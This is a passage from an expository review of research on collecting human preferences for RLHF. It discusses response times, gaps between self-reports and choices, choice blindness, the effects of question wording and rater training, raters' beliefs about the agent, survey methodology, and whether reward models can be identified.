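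Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, propose recovering that strength from response times. In this example, the minority decides in 0.33 units of time on average and the majority in 0.92. Choices of B therefore take 0.64 on average and choices of A take 0.92, which shows that some of B's supporters feel strongly. Their method weights each choice according to how quickly the person made it, then averages the weighted choices. They prove that with enough data the result approaches the true average preference, even if each person answers only once and anonymously. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, also use a drift-diffusion model but assume that one reward function fits everyone.

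The proof requires everybody to have the same threshold. If the minority were quick because they were careless, the method would count their haste as strong feeling. Averaging also assumes that one person's 6 points can offset 1 point from each of six other people, which is a moral judgement as well as a statistical one.

Echenique and colleagues tested the method on 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller payment today and a larger one after a delay of up to a year. They estimated each person's preferences separately and averaged them, then checked how closely each method could match this average from a pool of anonymous answers. With 5,000 answers, their method reached a cosine similarity of about 0.998, where 1 means two estimates give the same relative weight to money and delay. The Bradley–Terry model levelled off at 0.993 to 0.994. These figures correspond to errors of about 3.6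 degrees for their method and 6.5 degrees for Bradley–Terry. Their method was more accurate, but the Bradley–Terry model was already close, perhaps because these people's preferences didn't differ in the way that biases its estimates most.

Nobody knows yet whether the gain carries over to chatbots, because standard preference datasets don't include response times. Response times would also be harder to interpret there, since raters spend much of the time reading. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how annotators read pairs of replies. Those who went back and forth between the two replies at least twice disagreed with one another more often, which fits the idea that people choose more slowly when the options are close in value. But annotators who reread text agreed more often. Both habits take time, so a long response time could indicate either indecision or care.

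## Self-reports compared with observed choices

Apart from recording what people choose and how quickly, researchers can ask them what they want and why. The answers often disagree with the choices, and it isn't obvious which to believe. It helps to distinguish four kinds of evidence, illustrated here with somebody comparing two chatbots:

| Evidence | Example |
|---|---|
| Stated reason | "I picked this reply because it was more accurate" |
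| Stated attitude | "Accuracy matters to me, 90 out of 100" |
| Hypothetical choice | "If I had to pay for one of these chatbots, I'd pay for this one" |
| Choice with consequences | Paying for the chatbot |

An RLHF comparison falls between the last two rows. The rater sees actual replies and selects one, so the comparison is an observed choice. But raters usually have no use for the reply and earn the same whichever one they choose. Any consequences affect the people who later use the system.

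PRISM, the dataset of chatbot conversations in which Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent scores, is a partial exception. Up to four chatbots answered a participant's opening message, and the participant then continued the conversation with the one they had rated highest (*PRISM-X*, 2026). The top rating therefore had a small consequence for the participant.

### Reasons for a choice

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people have little direct access to the causes of their judgments. In one of their studies, 52 passers-by looked at four pairs of nylon stockings in a row and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everybody denied that it could have mattered when asked directly.

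In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent, among other things. Memorising the related words doubled how often students gave the target answers, such as Tide, from 10% to 20% on average. The students remembered nearly all the word pairs but almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said instead that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

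Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain a choice by working out what would plausibly lead somebody to make it. If so, their explanations are correct only when the plausible cause is the real one, and a rater who says they preferred a reply because it was clearer may be making an educated guess.

One objection to the stockings study is that its design hid the cause from the subjects. The effect of position is visible only across many people's choices, and each passer-by made just one. About a quarter of people would have chosen the rightmost pair even if position had no effect, so some of the denials were probably true. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller made a similar objection in 1978. Nisbett and Wilson admit that they looked for situations where they expected people to be wrong, so their studies can't show how often people's stated reasons are wrong in general.

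*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that critics of introspection have confused a decision with its causes. People may be able to observe themselves deciding, for example by noticing that they hesitated between two pairs of stockings, without knowing what caused the decision. On this view, the stockings study doesn't discredit introspection, because it asked people about causes. The argument doesn't much help a developer who asks raters for reasons in order to learn what caused their choices.

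### Missing a swapped choice

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. Sometimes the researchers secretly handed people the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. People noticed only 13% of these swaps at the time, and many confidently explained a choice they had never made. The researchers called this *choice blindness*.

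The preprint *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) used the same deception on people comparing chatbot replies. Each of 50 participants read 20 pairs of replies and picked the better one in each. For ten of the pairs, a new page then showed a single reply under a heading that said the participant had selected it, and asked for a justification. In four of those ten cases, the participant had actually rejected the reply shown.

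Participants failed to report 91% of the 200 swaps. One participant chose a reply that linked the name Lucifer to the planet Venus. The next page instead showed a reply that called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it for "specific and accurate information".

The 91% figure probably overstates how many swaps people missed. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the justification explicitly said that the reply wasn't the one the participant had chosen, so participants who only criticised the reply shown were counted as missing the swap. Some justifications described the original choice rather than the reply shown. Nine participants objected to none of their swaps but described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. Together with the 11 who caught at least one swap, they make up the 40% of participants who showed some awareness. Participants' pay didn't depend on catching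 errors, so they had little reason to object.

Wu replies that noticing a swap without objecting makes no difference to training, because it leaves the same record as not noticing. But in ordinary RLHF nobody swaps the answers. The rater's original click goes into the dataset, and failing to notice a later swap wouldn't make that click wrong.

People who fail to notice that their chosen reply was swapped for the rejected one may still have had a preference. Suppose Hana prefers reply A because it answers the question, while Ivan presses a button at random and also gets A. A second later, each sees reply B under a heading that says they chose it. Hana may have forgotten the exact wording of A, or may trust the heading more than her memory. Both write a justification for B, and the experimenters record both as having missed the swap. If they saw the original pair again, Hana would probably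 choose A, while Ivan would choose it half the time.

An experimenter could therefore repeat some pairs to find out how many participants resemble Hana. The repeated pairs should be ones the experimenter never swapped, because a swap can change people's minds. Wu cites earlier experiments in which people's later choices tended to follow the choice they had been tricked into believing they made.

Many of the preferences in Wu's study seem to have been weak. Participants agreed with the existing labels for the pairs only 56% of the time, when guessing would produce 50%. The selection rules also allowed pairs of replies that differed in little more than a tenth of their characters, and a swap between such similar replies would be easy to miss. In experiments on moral attitudes, where people probably cared more about their answers, participants caught between a third and a half of the swaps.

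### Risk attitudes and risk-taking

Attitudes are easier to check than reasons, because a researcher can test whether people who say they like risk also take more of it. *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits* (Frey, Pedroni and colleagues, 2017) reports such a test with 1,507 adults in Basel and Berlin. Over a full day, participants answered questionnaires about their attitudes to risk, reported how often they did risky things such as smoking, and completed eight behavioural tasks, including one in which they pumped up a simulated balloon that could burst. Seven of the tasks paid real money.

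Self-reported attitudes were almost unrelated to behaviour in the tasks, with an average correlation of 0.06. The average correlation was 0.08 between different tasks and 0.20 between different attitude measures. Among the 109 participants who returned after six months, the average correlation between first and second results was 0.68 for self-reported attitudes and 0.46 for the tasks.

The lower figure limits how well the tasks could ever have agreed with the attitudes. The correlation between two sessions estimates a measure's *reliability*, the share of the differences between people's scores that isn't random noise. Noise weakens correlations as follows:

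observed correlation = correlation without noise × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

The questionnaires had a reliability of 0.68 and the tasks 0.46. Even if both measured exactly the same trait, their scores would correlate at only about 0.56, the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. The observed correlation was 0.06, and dividing it by 0.56 to correct for unreliability raises it only to 0.11. Frey and colleagues made this correction separately for each pair of measures and still found a clear gap between attitudes and behaviour, although they warn that the correction is untrustworthy for the least reliable tasks.

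*A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) supports them with a much larger analysis, which combined 358 measures of risk preference from 579,114 people. Estimated reliability was 0.61 for self-reported attitudes and 0.25 for behavioural tasks, which would limit the correlation between the two to about 0.39. The observed correlations between different kinds of measure were around 0.1 or lower. Reliability explained less than 1% of the variation in how well pairs of measures agreed, so the measures probably disagree mainly because they capture different things.

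A stable self-report can still be inaccurate, since people can be wrong about themselves in the same way for years. Frey and colleagues reply that self-reports of a related trait, impulsivity, correlate at about 0.5 with the judgments of people who know the person, compared with only about 0.1 for behavioural tasks. Self-reported attitudes to risk also correlated better with risky activities than the tasks did (0.13 against 0.03), but those activities were self-reported too. *The link between cognitive abilities and risk preference depends on measurement* notes that self-reports draw on a person's past experience, whereas behavioural tasks often present unfamiliar kinds of choices, which may give self-reports an advantage.

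Behavioural tasks are still useful for studying how preferences form. Reliability measures how well a task distinguishes between people. A task that is very poor at identifying the most cautious person can still detect that a change of wording makes everybody slightly more cautious. The van experiments mostly look for such shared tendencies. Low reliability is a serious problem, however, for a developer who wants to fit a chatbot to each user and so needs to know how users differ.

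### Choices with consequences

Economists use the term *hypothetical bias* for the gap between what people say they would pay and what they actually pay. James Murphy and colleagues combined 83 comparisons from 28 studies in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (2005). In the median comparison, the hypothetical value was 1.35 times the actual one, and in a few the gap was far larger.

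Researchers can reduce the problem with an *incentive-compatible* procedure, in which an honest answer serves the person's own interests. Suppose Jonas would get $6 worth of enjoyment from a mug. A common procedure, which Becker, DeGroot and Marschak introduced in 1964, works like this:

1. Jonas names the highest price he would pay.
2. The experimenter draws a price at random, say between $0 and $10.
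3. If the drawn price is no higher than the one Jonas named, he buys the mug at the drawn price.
4. If the drawn price is higher, he keeps his money and gets no mug.

Jonas's answer affects whether he buys the mug but not how much he pays for it. If he exaggerates and names $8, he may have to pay $7 for something worth $6 to him. If he tries to bargain and names $4, he may miss the chance to buy it for $5. By naming $6 he avoids both mistakes.

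Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiment used a roulette wheel in a version of this procedure for sellers, and many of the students still reversed their preferences. Good incentives give people a reason to report their preferences honestly, but can't create a stable preference in people who don't have one.

When people make choices rather than state prices, the experimenter can carry out one of their choices at random, as Peterson and colleagues did with gambles. Because people don't know which choice will count, they should treat each one as if it will. A chatbot developer could do something similar by letting raters ask their own questions and keep only the replies they choose. But this would work only for questions whose answers the raters need, and they might still choose a wrong reply.

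Real consequences can also change moral choices. In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (2018), Dries Bostyn and colleagues showed participants two cages, one with five mice and one with a single mouse, and told them that the five mice would get a painful electric shock unless the participant pressed a button to shock the single mouse instead. The shocks were fake, but participants didn't know that. Of those who faced the mice, 84% pressed the button, while 66% of a separate group said they would press it in a hypothetical version. People's answers to a set of standard moral dilemmas did not predict whether they would press the button when they faced the mice.

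The two situations differed in more than their consequences, since one group had live animals in front of them and a countdown. Some participants may also have suspected that no researcher would really shock the mice. We therefore can't conclude that the 84% figure reflects people's true moral views better than the 66% figure. Even if the gap comes entirely from the difference in consequences, a developer who wants an AI system to follow people's considered judgment might prefer the answers given in the calmer, hypothetical situation.

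### Choices people don't endorse

People's choices may not reflect what they want, even when the consequences are real. Someone may open the same app every morning out of habit, buy a useless medicine because they believe it works, or drive to work because there is no bus. Bagaïni and colleagues point out that how often people do risky things depends on opportunity and addiction as well as on their appetite for risk. For example, someone who doesn't own a car has few chances to drive dangerously.

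RLHF raters have similar problems. A rater who sees two bad replies can only choose the less bad one. Raters' choices can also rest on false beliefs, which confident writing may encourage. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, cite earlier research in which people judged assertive replies to be more factual than they were. Making raters live with their choices would not correct this mistake unless they later learned that the reply was wrong.

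Social media companies rank posts by predicting what each user will do, so the gap between what people choose and what they want matters particularly to them. In April 2023, Twitter's ranking relied on predicted behaviour such as replying, retweeting or lingering on a tweet. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested whether users wanted the tweets that Twitter's ranking selected. In February 2023, the researchers collected the top ten tweets from the ranked timelines of 806 users and the ten latest tweets from the accounts each user followed. The users then saw the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like them.

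Overall, users rated the ranked tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the latest ones. They rated the ranked political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the latest political tweets. The ranked tweets also expressed more anger and more hostility towards users' political opponents, and left users feeling worse about those opponents.

Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spend more time on the platform when it ranks tweets by predicted engagement. Milli and colleagues therefore argue that the ranking matched how people behaved better than what they said they preferred, particularly for politics. This comparison is indirect, because the evidence about time comes from separate experiments, not from the clicks of the 806 users. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. But they all chose which accounts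 to follow, so the latest tweets from those accounts are a useful baseline, and the choice of accounts alone can't explain the angry tweets in the ranked timeline.

Milli and colleagues also built a third timeline by picking, from the roughly 20 tweets each user had judged, the ten that the user most wanted to see. It contained less anger and less partisan content than the ranked timeline, mostly because it had fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the user's own side. Hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. People seem to want some divisive content even when they stop to think about it, so stated preferences don't remove all the unattractive parts of people's behaviour. Users may also have had few polite tweets from their opponents to choose from, because there were only about 20 tweets and the engagement ranking had picked about half of them.

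### Stated priorities and ratings in PRISM

Before talking to any chatbots, PRISM participants rated how important various qualities of a reply were to them, such as factuality, creativity and safety. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* reports that these priorities were only weakly related to the reasons people later gave for their choices. Chen and colleagues examined whether people's stated priorities for seven of the qualities matched what they rewarded in their ratings, using 29,347 ratings from 1,396 participants.

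Whether people's stated priorities match their ratings depends on how researchers measure each quality. To check whether someone who says facts matter most also rates factual replies higher, a researcher needs to measure how factual each reply is. Chen and colleagues first used simple features of the text, such as the number of figures and capitalised words per 100 words. People who gave a quality a higher priority hardly rewarded the matching feature any more than others did. The average difference was 0.09 points on the 100-point rating scale, too small to distinguish from zero.

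Chen and colleagues then used other participants' judgments to measure how strong each chatbot was on each quality. By this measure, people did give higher ratings to chatbots that were strong on the qualities they had said were important. The average difference rose to 0.93 points, and it disappeared when the researchers deliberately matched each priority with the wrong quality.

The first result therefore reflects the text features more than the participants. The number of figures and capitalised words in a reply had almost no relation to how factual people thought it was. The second result is more convincing, but it comes from averages over many people's judgments of the replies they had chosen. Chatbots that scored well on one quality also tended to score well on the others, so it is hard to isolate any single quality.

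Reply length was the best predictor of ratings, although the survey had never mentioned it. Among replies to the same prompt, an increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a rating 5.6 points higher. Participants' priorities among the seven qualities did not predict how much they rewarded length, but those who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones. The researchers' software, which may have missed some requests, found that 7% of participants asked for shorter replies at least once and 24% asked for longer ones.

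Participants also rated how much each quality had influenced their choice. These influence ratings closely followed how well they thought the chosen reply did on that quality, and barely followed its length or other measured features. Nisbett and Wilson would have predicted something similar, with people rewarding length but saying they chose the reply because it was helpful. But longer replies may in fact be more helpful, and the study can't show that length itself led people to rate them higher. Participants also gave both sets of ratings on the same occasion, so they may have repeated one answer in the other.

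As in the research on risk, self-reports were much more repeatable than estimates from behaviour. When Chen and colleagues randomly split each person's conversations into two halves, the reasons people gave in one half correlated with those in the other at 0.55 to 0.76, while estimates of how much each person rewarded particular features correlated at only about 0.02. Such a low correlation is consistent with people having stable tastes. The researchers found evidence of lasting differences between people, especially over length, and when they simulated participants with differences of that size and a typical history of six conversations each, the estimates were nearly as unrepeatable as the real ones.

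Asking people for their priorities did not make up for the short histories. A model that ignored individual differences was right 65.8% of the time about which of two replies a person would rate higher. Adding people's stated priorities did not detectably improve its accuracy, and adding their written feedback raised accuracy by 0.13 percentage points. Switching to a better model that still treated everybody alike raised it by 1.11 points.

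## How wording, training and purpose change the answers

A developer can try to change people's answers to fit a formula, rather than look for a formula that fits them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried this in the van game by displaying extra numbers, by training people to follow a rule, and by rewording the question. Other researchers, who weren't aiming at any formula, have changed people's answers by changing what they believed about the agent or by telling them that their choices would train an AI.

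### Displays, lessons and questions

In each experiment, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues picked a target account, pushed one group towards it, and compared that group with a control group. The table shows the share of answers that the target account predicted correctly.

| What changed | Target account | Control group | Changed group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers on display | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% |
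| Numbers on display | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training, same game | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training, same game | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, new game | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Training, new game | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Question | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Question | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |
| Question, map with tunnels | Change in expected return | 67.8% | 69.4% |
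| Question, map with tunnels | Regret | 65.9% | 61.2% |

In the display experiment, everybody answered the question "Which shows better behavior?" One group of 39 people saw each clip's partial return, labelled "score", and another group of 43 saw its regret, labelled "opportunity cost". The 42 controls saw only the clips. Nobody told the subjects to use the numbers, but in both groups choices moved strongly towards the clip with the better number (p < 0.01). About a quarter of the answers still didn't match the numbers, some perhaps because the two clips had the same score.

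A developer couldn't use this display in practice, because calculating either number requires the reward function that the program is trying to learn. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues offer it as a proof of concept. The size of the effect is uncertain, because some of the gain in accuracy could come from the groups having judged different mixtures of clips. Pairs in which one van finishes early made up 46% of the partial-return group's pairs and 41% of the regret group's, but only 21% of the control group's.

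The training experiment is cleaner in this respect because all three groups, of ten people each, judged the same 500 pairs. People in the partial-return group learned to calculate a route's "score so far". They then practised on 18 pairs of clips, 12 of them with feedback, and the instructions warned them not to base their choice on how well the van might do later. The regret group learned to calculate the "biggest possible final score", which is the partial return plus the value of the end state. This score can rank two clips by regret when both start in the same place, as they did here. Subjects without training finished in about half the time.

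The training groups also got a different question. Controls answered "Which path do you prefer?", while the partial-return group answered "which path has the highest score so far?" and the regret group had to pick the path with the highest possible final score. Anyone who understood these instructions could answer correctly without changing how they form preferences. The experiment therefore shows that people can follow a rule they have been taught and asked to apply. A group that received the lessons and then the controls' question would show whether the lessons alone have any effect.

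The lessons may simply have taught people the game's rewards more thoroughly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that a group with a better grasp of the rewards should fit both accounts better. That argument works well for the partial-return group, which fitted partial return better than the controls did and regret worse, but it is less convincing for the regret group, which seems to have fitted both accounts better than the controls. The researchers excluded only 1 of 11 people from the regret group for failing the quiz or preferring a sheep collision, compared with 9 of 19 controls. These numbers are small, but they suggest that calculating final scores helped people understand the game.

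The researchers taught new groups of ten in the van game and then collected their preferences in the spaceship game to test whether the training carried over. Training in partial return carried over strongly, but training in regret had no detectable effect. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue. The regret group rated the difficulty of staying focused at 2.4 on average, compared with 1.2 for the partial-return group, on a seven-point scale where 1 means "very easy". But 2.4 is still near the easy end, so fatigue seems an incomplete explanation. Regret is also harder to work out in an unfamiliar game, since people have to find the best remaining route, whereas partial return only requires them to add up a new list of values. The control group's preferences also already matched regret 73% of the time, which left less room for improvement.

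Rewording the question is the cheapest change for a developer to make. In groups of nine, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared three wordings:

- **Neutral:** "Which path do you prefer?"
- **Partial return:** "Which path has better immediate outcomes?"
- **Regret:** "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

The "immediate outcomes" wording moved answers significantly towards partial return (p < 0.05), though people who saw it still gave some weight to where the van ended up. The "decision-making" wording made no significant difference (p = 0.69), perhaps because people already judge decisions when asked which path they prefer. If so, this is further evidence that the word "behavior" explains little of regret's lead in the 2022 van experiment.

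The researchers chose these wordings by voting among themselves, and other phrasings might work better. One of the losing candidates was "Which path would be better if the task ended after the path?", which excludes later outcomes much more explicitly than "immediate outcomes" does.

On the map with tunnels, where chance matters, ten people answered the "decision-making" question and ten answered "Which path do you prefer to start with?", which the researchers hoped would make people consider both the rewards so far and the van's final position. Neither group's answers fitted the intended account significantly better than the controls' answers did (p = 0.41 and p = 0.88 respectively). But the "start with" question significantly improved the fit to regret, an account it was not meant to favour. The main text reports this effect at p < 0.05 and an appendix at p < 0.01.

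That shift is weak evidence about psychology. Regret and change in expected return make the same prediction unless a van enters a tunnel, so a wording that makes answers fit one account better should usually do the same for the other. The researchers also ran several tests on answers from only a few dozen people, and treated each person's answers as independent of each other. For developers, the result is still a warning that a question's wording can move answers in a direction its author didn't intend.

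### Whether the values stay the same

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues claim that they do not change people's values. In the van game, this claim means that subjects kept using the prices they had learned and only combined them differently.

A survey after the training experiments offers some support for the idea that training changes only how people answer. Subjects rated how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, from 1 for "always disagreed" to 7 for "always agreed". Those trained in partial return averaged 4.2 in the van game and 4.8 in the spaceship version, while those trained in regret averaged 6.3 and 6.6. The partial-return group in the spaceship version followed the rule in 86% of its answers although it agreed with the rule only moderately, so these subjects seem to have been following instructions. The ratings also fit the evidence that regret comes more naturally to people.

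Disagreeing with a rule for combining prices doesn't show that the prices themselves stayed fixed. An experimenter could test this with complete journeys that start in the same place. When chance plays no part, partial return and regret always rank such journeys in the same order, so a change in how people summarise clips shouldn't affect their answers.

Suppose one van crosses two brick squares and then reaches the destination, for a total of −2 − 2 + 50 = 46. Another takes a longer route, with five plain-road moves before the last one, for a total of 45. The first journey is better by 1 under both accounts. If people trained in partial return chose the longer journey more often than the controls did, the most likely explanation would be that they had come to dislike brick more than its score justified. If both groups chose it equally often over many such pairs, the result would support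 Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues.

The experimenter could also let people drive the van for real money before and after the training, to see whether their routes change, and ask the neutral question again a week later. If answers return to normal, the training probably had no lasting effect. If they don't, people may have changed either their values or their habits of summarising, and the complete journeys would help to show which.

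These tests are harder to run with ordinary raters, who bring their own values and may still be forming them as they answer. Asking them about "immediate outcomes" might lead them to decide that immediate outcomes are what matter.

### Beliefs about the agent

People's answers may also depend on how well they expect the agent to perform. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver. Someone who expects the car to swerve now and then should prefer the inland road, even after watching a clip of the car driving perfectly along the cliff.

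The regret account has no place for this thought, because it assumes the best possible play. Dandekar and colleagues replace the best player with the agent the rater has in mind. Write Q_b(s, a) for the total reward the rater expects if the agent takes action a in state s and then behaves as the rater imagines it would, and V_b(s) for the reward the rater expects from that state overall. A segment's worth is then

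belief-based worth = the sum, over all steps in the segment, of Q_b(s, a) − V_b(s)

If the rater imagines a perfect agent, this equals minus the regret.

Dandekar and colleagues give an example in which a safe move leads to a reward of 0 and a risky move leads to a second choice, between gaining 10 and losing 10. Raters compare two clips, each showing only the first move. The regret account assumes that the agent will choose correctly, so the risky move is worth 10 more than the safe one and over 99.99% of raters should prefer it. But for a rater who thinks the agent will choose correctly only 40% of the time, the risky move is worth 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 10 = −2, and the chance of preferring the safe clip is 88%. Partial return predicts an even split, since neither clip contains any reward.

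Marklund and Van Roy's bootstrapped return could produce the same answer, because a rater's estimate of what comes next can reflect a low opinion of the agent. Dandekar and colleagues add a specific claim about where that estimate comes from, which an experimenter can test by changing the rater's opinion of the agent.

They did this with videos from a driving simulator. One group first watched a car obey the law and safely overtake a slower car. Another watched a car drift across lanes and crash into obstacles, and a control group watched no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. Both clips in a pair showed only legal driving along the same route for the same length of time, but the car drove faster in one and more cautiously in the other. In one pair, for example, the car overtook a slow driver in one clip and stayed behind in the other.

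Dandekar and colleagues recruited 259 people. Of the 146 who passed the attention checks, they dropped eight at random to leave 46 in each group. They averaged each person's 15 judgments to avoid treating them as independent. People who had seen the crashes preferred cautious driving more than people who had seen the competent car (p = 0.015). The effect size was a Cliff's delta of 0.31, which means that in a random pair with one person from each of these two groups, the one who had seen the crashes would be the more cautious about two times in three, ignoring ties. Neither group differed significantly from the controls.

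This is decent evidence that the videos changed people's answers, but weaker evidence that they did so by changing beliefs about the car. A crash could also remind people how much they care about safety, which would change their values, or at least which values come to mind. Dandekar and colleagues checked beliefs by asking people to comment on the car after the video, and GPT-4 rated the comments about the crashing car as less favourable. But people had just watched it crash, so they may have been describing the video rather than what they expected of the car in later clips. A further experiment could show some people the same crashes with a different car or a human driver. If they became just as cautious about the original car, their beliefs about its ability would be a poor explanation.

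The analysis also used only answers that people gave with extremely high confidence. The videos may have affected which answers people felt sure of, so excluding the other answers could have created or hidden part of the difference. Analyzing all the answers would show whether it did.

Dandekar and colleagues argue that raters should hold whichever belief about the agent's abilities leads to the best agent after training. That belief depends on what the agent can learn to do, so raters shouldn't always imagine a perfect agent, even though the developer wants one. The researchers simulated an agent crossing a grid with cliffs near its goal. When the agent moved at random half the time, answers from a simulated rater who knew this led to an average return of −7.4, compared with −8.5 when the rater assumed perfect play. But when the agent moved at random only 10% of the time, assuming perfect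 play led to a higher return (3.1) than knowing the true rate (1.5).

Two raters who care equally about speed and safety may give different answers about the same clip if one has read about a self-driving car accident and the other rides in a self-driving car every week. Dandekar and colleagues suggest telling raters about an agent's known limitations, or showing them its recent behaviour as training goes on. Either would at least give raters a shared understanding of the agent.

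### Knowing that the answers will train an AI

Raters in RLHF usually know that their answers will train a system, and people sometimes behave differently when they know this. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) studied this effect in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* using the *ultimatum game*, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects. If Lena is offered $2 out of $10, she can accept and leave the proposer with $8, or reject the offer and leave both of them with nothing. Someone who cares only about money should accept any positive offer, but many people reject offers they consider unfair.

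Treiman and colleagues ran five experiments in which people played a game that involved responding to offers to split money, made by other participants or by an AI. They told some players that their decisions would teach an AI to play the game. According to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (2024), a university account of the research, each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 participants, and payouts ranged from $1 to $6. People who thought they were training an AI were consistently more likely to hold out for a fair share, even when it cost them money.

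Players also kept seeking fair splits after the researchers told them that their decisions no longer trained the AI, WashU reports. If they had rejected unfair offers only to influence the AI, they should have stopped. They may have formed a habit, or wanted to be consistent with their earlier choices. Either way, the result suggests that a change in how people answer can persist beyond the situation that produced it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did not check whether the effects of their training or wording lasted.

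Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) later asked, in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, whether people reject these offers on impulse or after deliberating. In three more experiments, they told some participants that they would train an AI. In a follow-up session, the AI would respond to proposals made either by the participants themselves or by others. A calculating participant who expected to face the AI later should have accepted low offers. Lena, for example, could take the $2 now, teach the AI to accept low offers too, and later offer it $2 while keeping $8 for herself. Participants rejected unfair offers instead, and Treiman and colleagues conclude that they relied more on intuition than on deliberation.

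That conclusion assumes that people who deliberate would aim to make money. Lena might think carefully and decide that an AI ought to refuse bad deals, even if that costs her money. The 2024 paper describes people as changing their behaviour to instil desired routines in AI, which sounds more like a plan than an impulse. Limiting the time people have to decide could help separate these explanations. If the rejections are intuitive, they should be at least as common when people have to hurry.

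It is also unclear how far the finding applies to RLHF. In the ultimatum game, money conflicts with a strong norm of fairness, and no comparable norm applies to whether a van drives on brick or plain road. But chatbot raters often judge politeness, honesty or harm, and their views about how an AI should behave may well differ from what they would enjoy themselves. Someone who likes sarcastic replies might still choose a polite one because they think a chatbot should be polite to strangers.

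A developer building a chatbot for the general public may prefer that answer, since it takes other users into account, but it is misleading for a developer who wants to learn what this particular person likes. A rater's click looks the same in both cases, so the developer has to tell raters whether to choose for users in general or for themselves. An experimenter could measure the difference by telling half the raters that their choices will train a public system and the other half that their choices will affect only the replies they get themselves.

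### Preference collection as a survey

Survey researchers have long had to deal with answers that change with the wording, the purpose and who is asking. In *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) argue that RLHF is partly survey research, because developers collect, filter and combine people's judgments, and partly content moderation, because those judgments determine what a system may say. They find that current practice falls short of survey standards in four areas: whether questions measure what they should, whose preferences the data represent, how developers combine answers, and how they interpret the result.

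The first of these is *construct validity*. A developer who asks which reply is more "helpful" needs to know what raters take the word to mean. Survey researchers often test a question on a small group and ask people how they understood it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues chose their wordings by a vote among researchers who already knew the difference between regret and partial return. Interviews with a few subjects might have revealed in advance that they didn't understand "Which path do you prefer to start with?" as the researchers intended.

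A survey also has to define its population, the group whose views it is supposed to represent. In the experiment on wording, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues recruited fluent English speakers in the United States and excluded 33 of 60 people. That may not matter much for a basic question about how people judge a van, but a similar filter on raters for a chatbot used around the world could exclude most of its users. A developer could at least report who was invited, who was excluded and why, and check whether the excluded people would have answered differently.

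Developers often keep only the majority choice when they combine raters' answers. Storing each rater's answer would preserve the difference between a reply that 51% of raters prefer and one that 95% prefer. It would also let developers combine the answers differently later without collecting them again.

A developer who uses only one wording can't tell how much of the result depends on it. Survey researchers use a *split-ballot* experiment, which randomly assigns people to different versions of a question. With the van, the "immediate outcomes" question raised the accuracy of partial return by 10 percentage points. A developer who gave each version to half the raters would see that difference without collecting more answers. The developer would also need to store the wording, instructions and stated purpose with every answer, so that nobody later pools answers to different questions by mistake.

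Which wording is right depends on what the developer wants to know, so survey methods can't settle it. They can show, for instance, that raters are harsher on a reply when the question mentions children, but not whether the question should mention them. D'Alonzo and colleagues point out that developers tell raters in advance how to interpret good behaviour, then filter out or collapse the raters' disagreements. In their view, this builds value judgments into the system that outsiders find hard to examine. They read OpenAI's public reports and documentation from 2017 onwards and conclude that current disclosure isn't enough for outsiders to evaluate whether deployed systems reflect a range of views.

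Detailed instructions are a problem if the aim is to find out what people prefer, but they are normal in content moderation, where the aim is to apply a policy consistently. Suppose two raters disagree about whether a reply on drug doses is harmful. A survey researcher would record both opinions, while a moderator would look up the policy and mark one as an error. Developers can't know whether to keep or correct the disagreement until they decide which of these jobs their raters are doing.

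## What a wrong preference model does to the learned reward

A program that turns raters' answers into a reward function usually assumes that their preferences follow partial return. The usual defence of this assumption is that it may describe people badly, but systems trained on it often behave well, which is what a developer cares about. Proofs, simulations and the human answers from the van game show how far this defence is justified.

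### What unlimited answers would reveal

Suppose people follow the assumed preference model exactly and compare every possible pair of segments of a given length an unlimited number of times. The model is *identifiable* if the program is then guaranteed to find a reward function with the same best behaviour as the true one. The program need not recover the true rewards themselves, since doubling them all, for example, doesn't change which behaviour is best.

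Knox and colleagues proved that regret is identifiable. Their argument runs as follows:

1. With unlimited answers, the reward function with the lowest loss reproduces the probability of every answer.
2. It therefore ranks all segments by regret in the same order as the true reward function does.
3. The segments at the top of that ranking have zero regret, so they contain only best moves.
4. Together, these segments contain every best move in every state, which settles the best behaviour.

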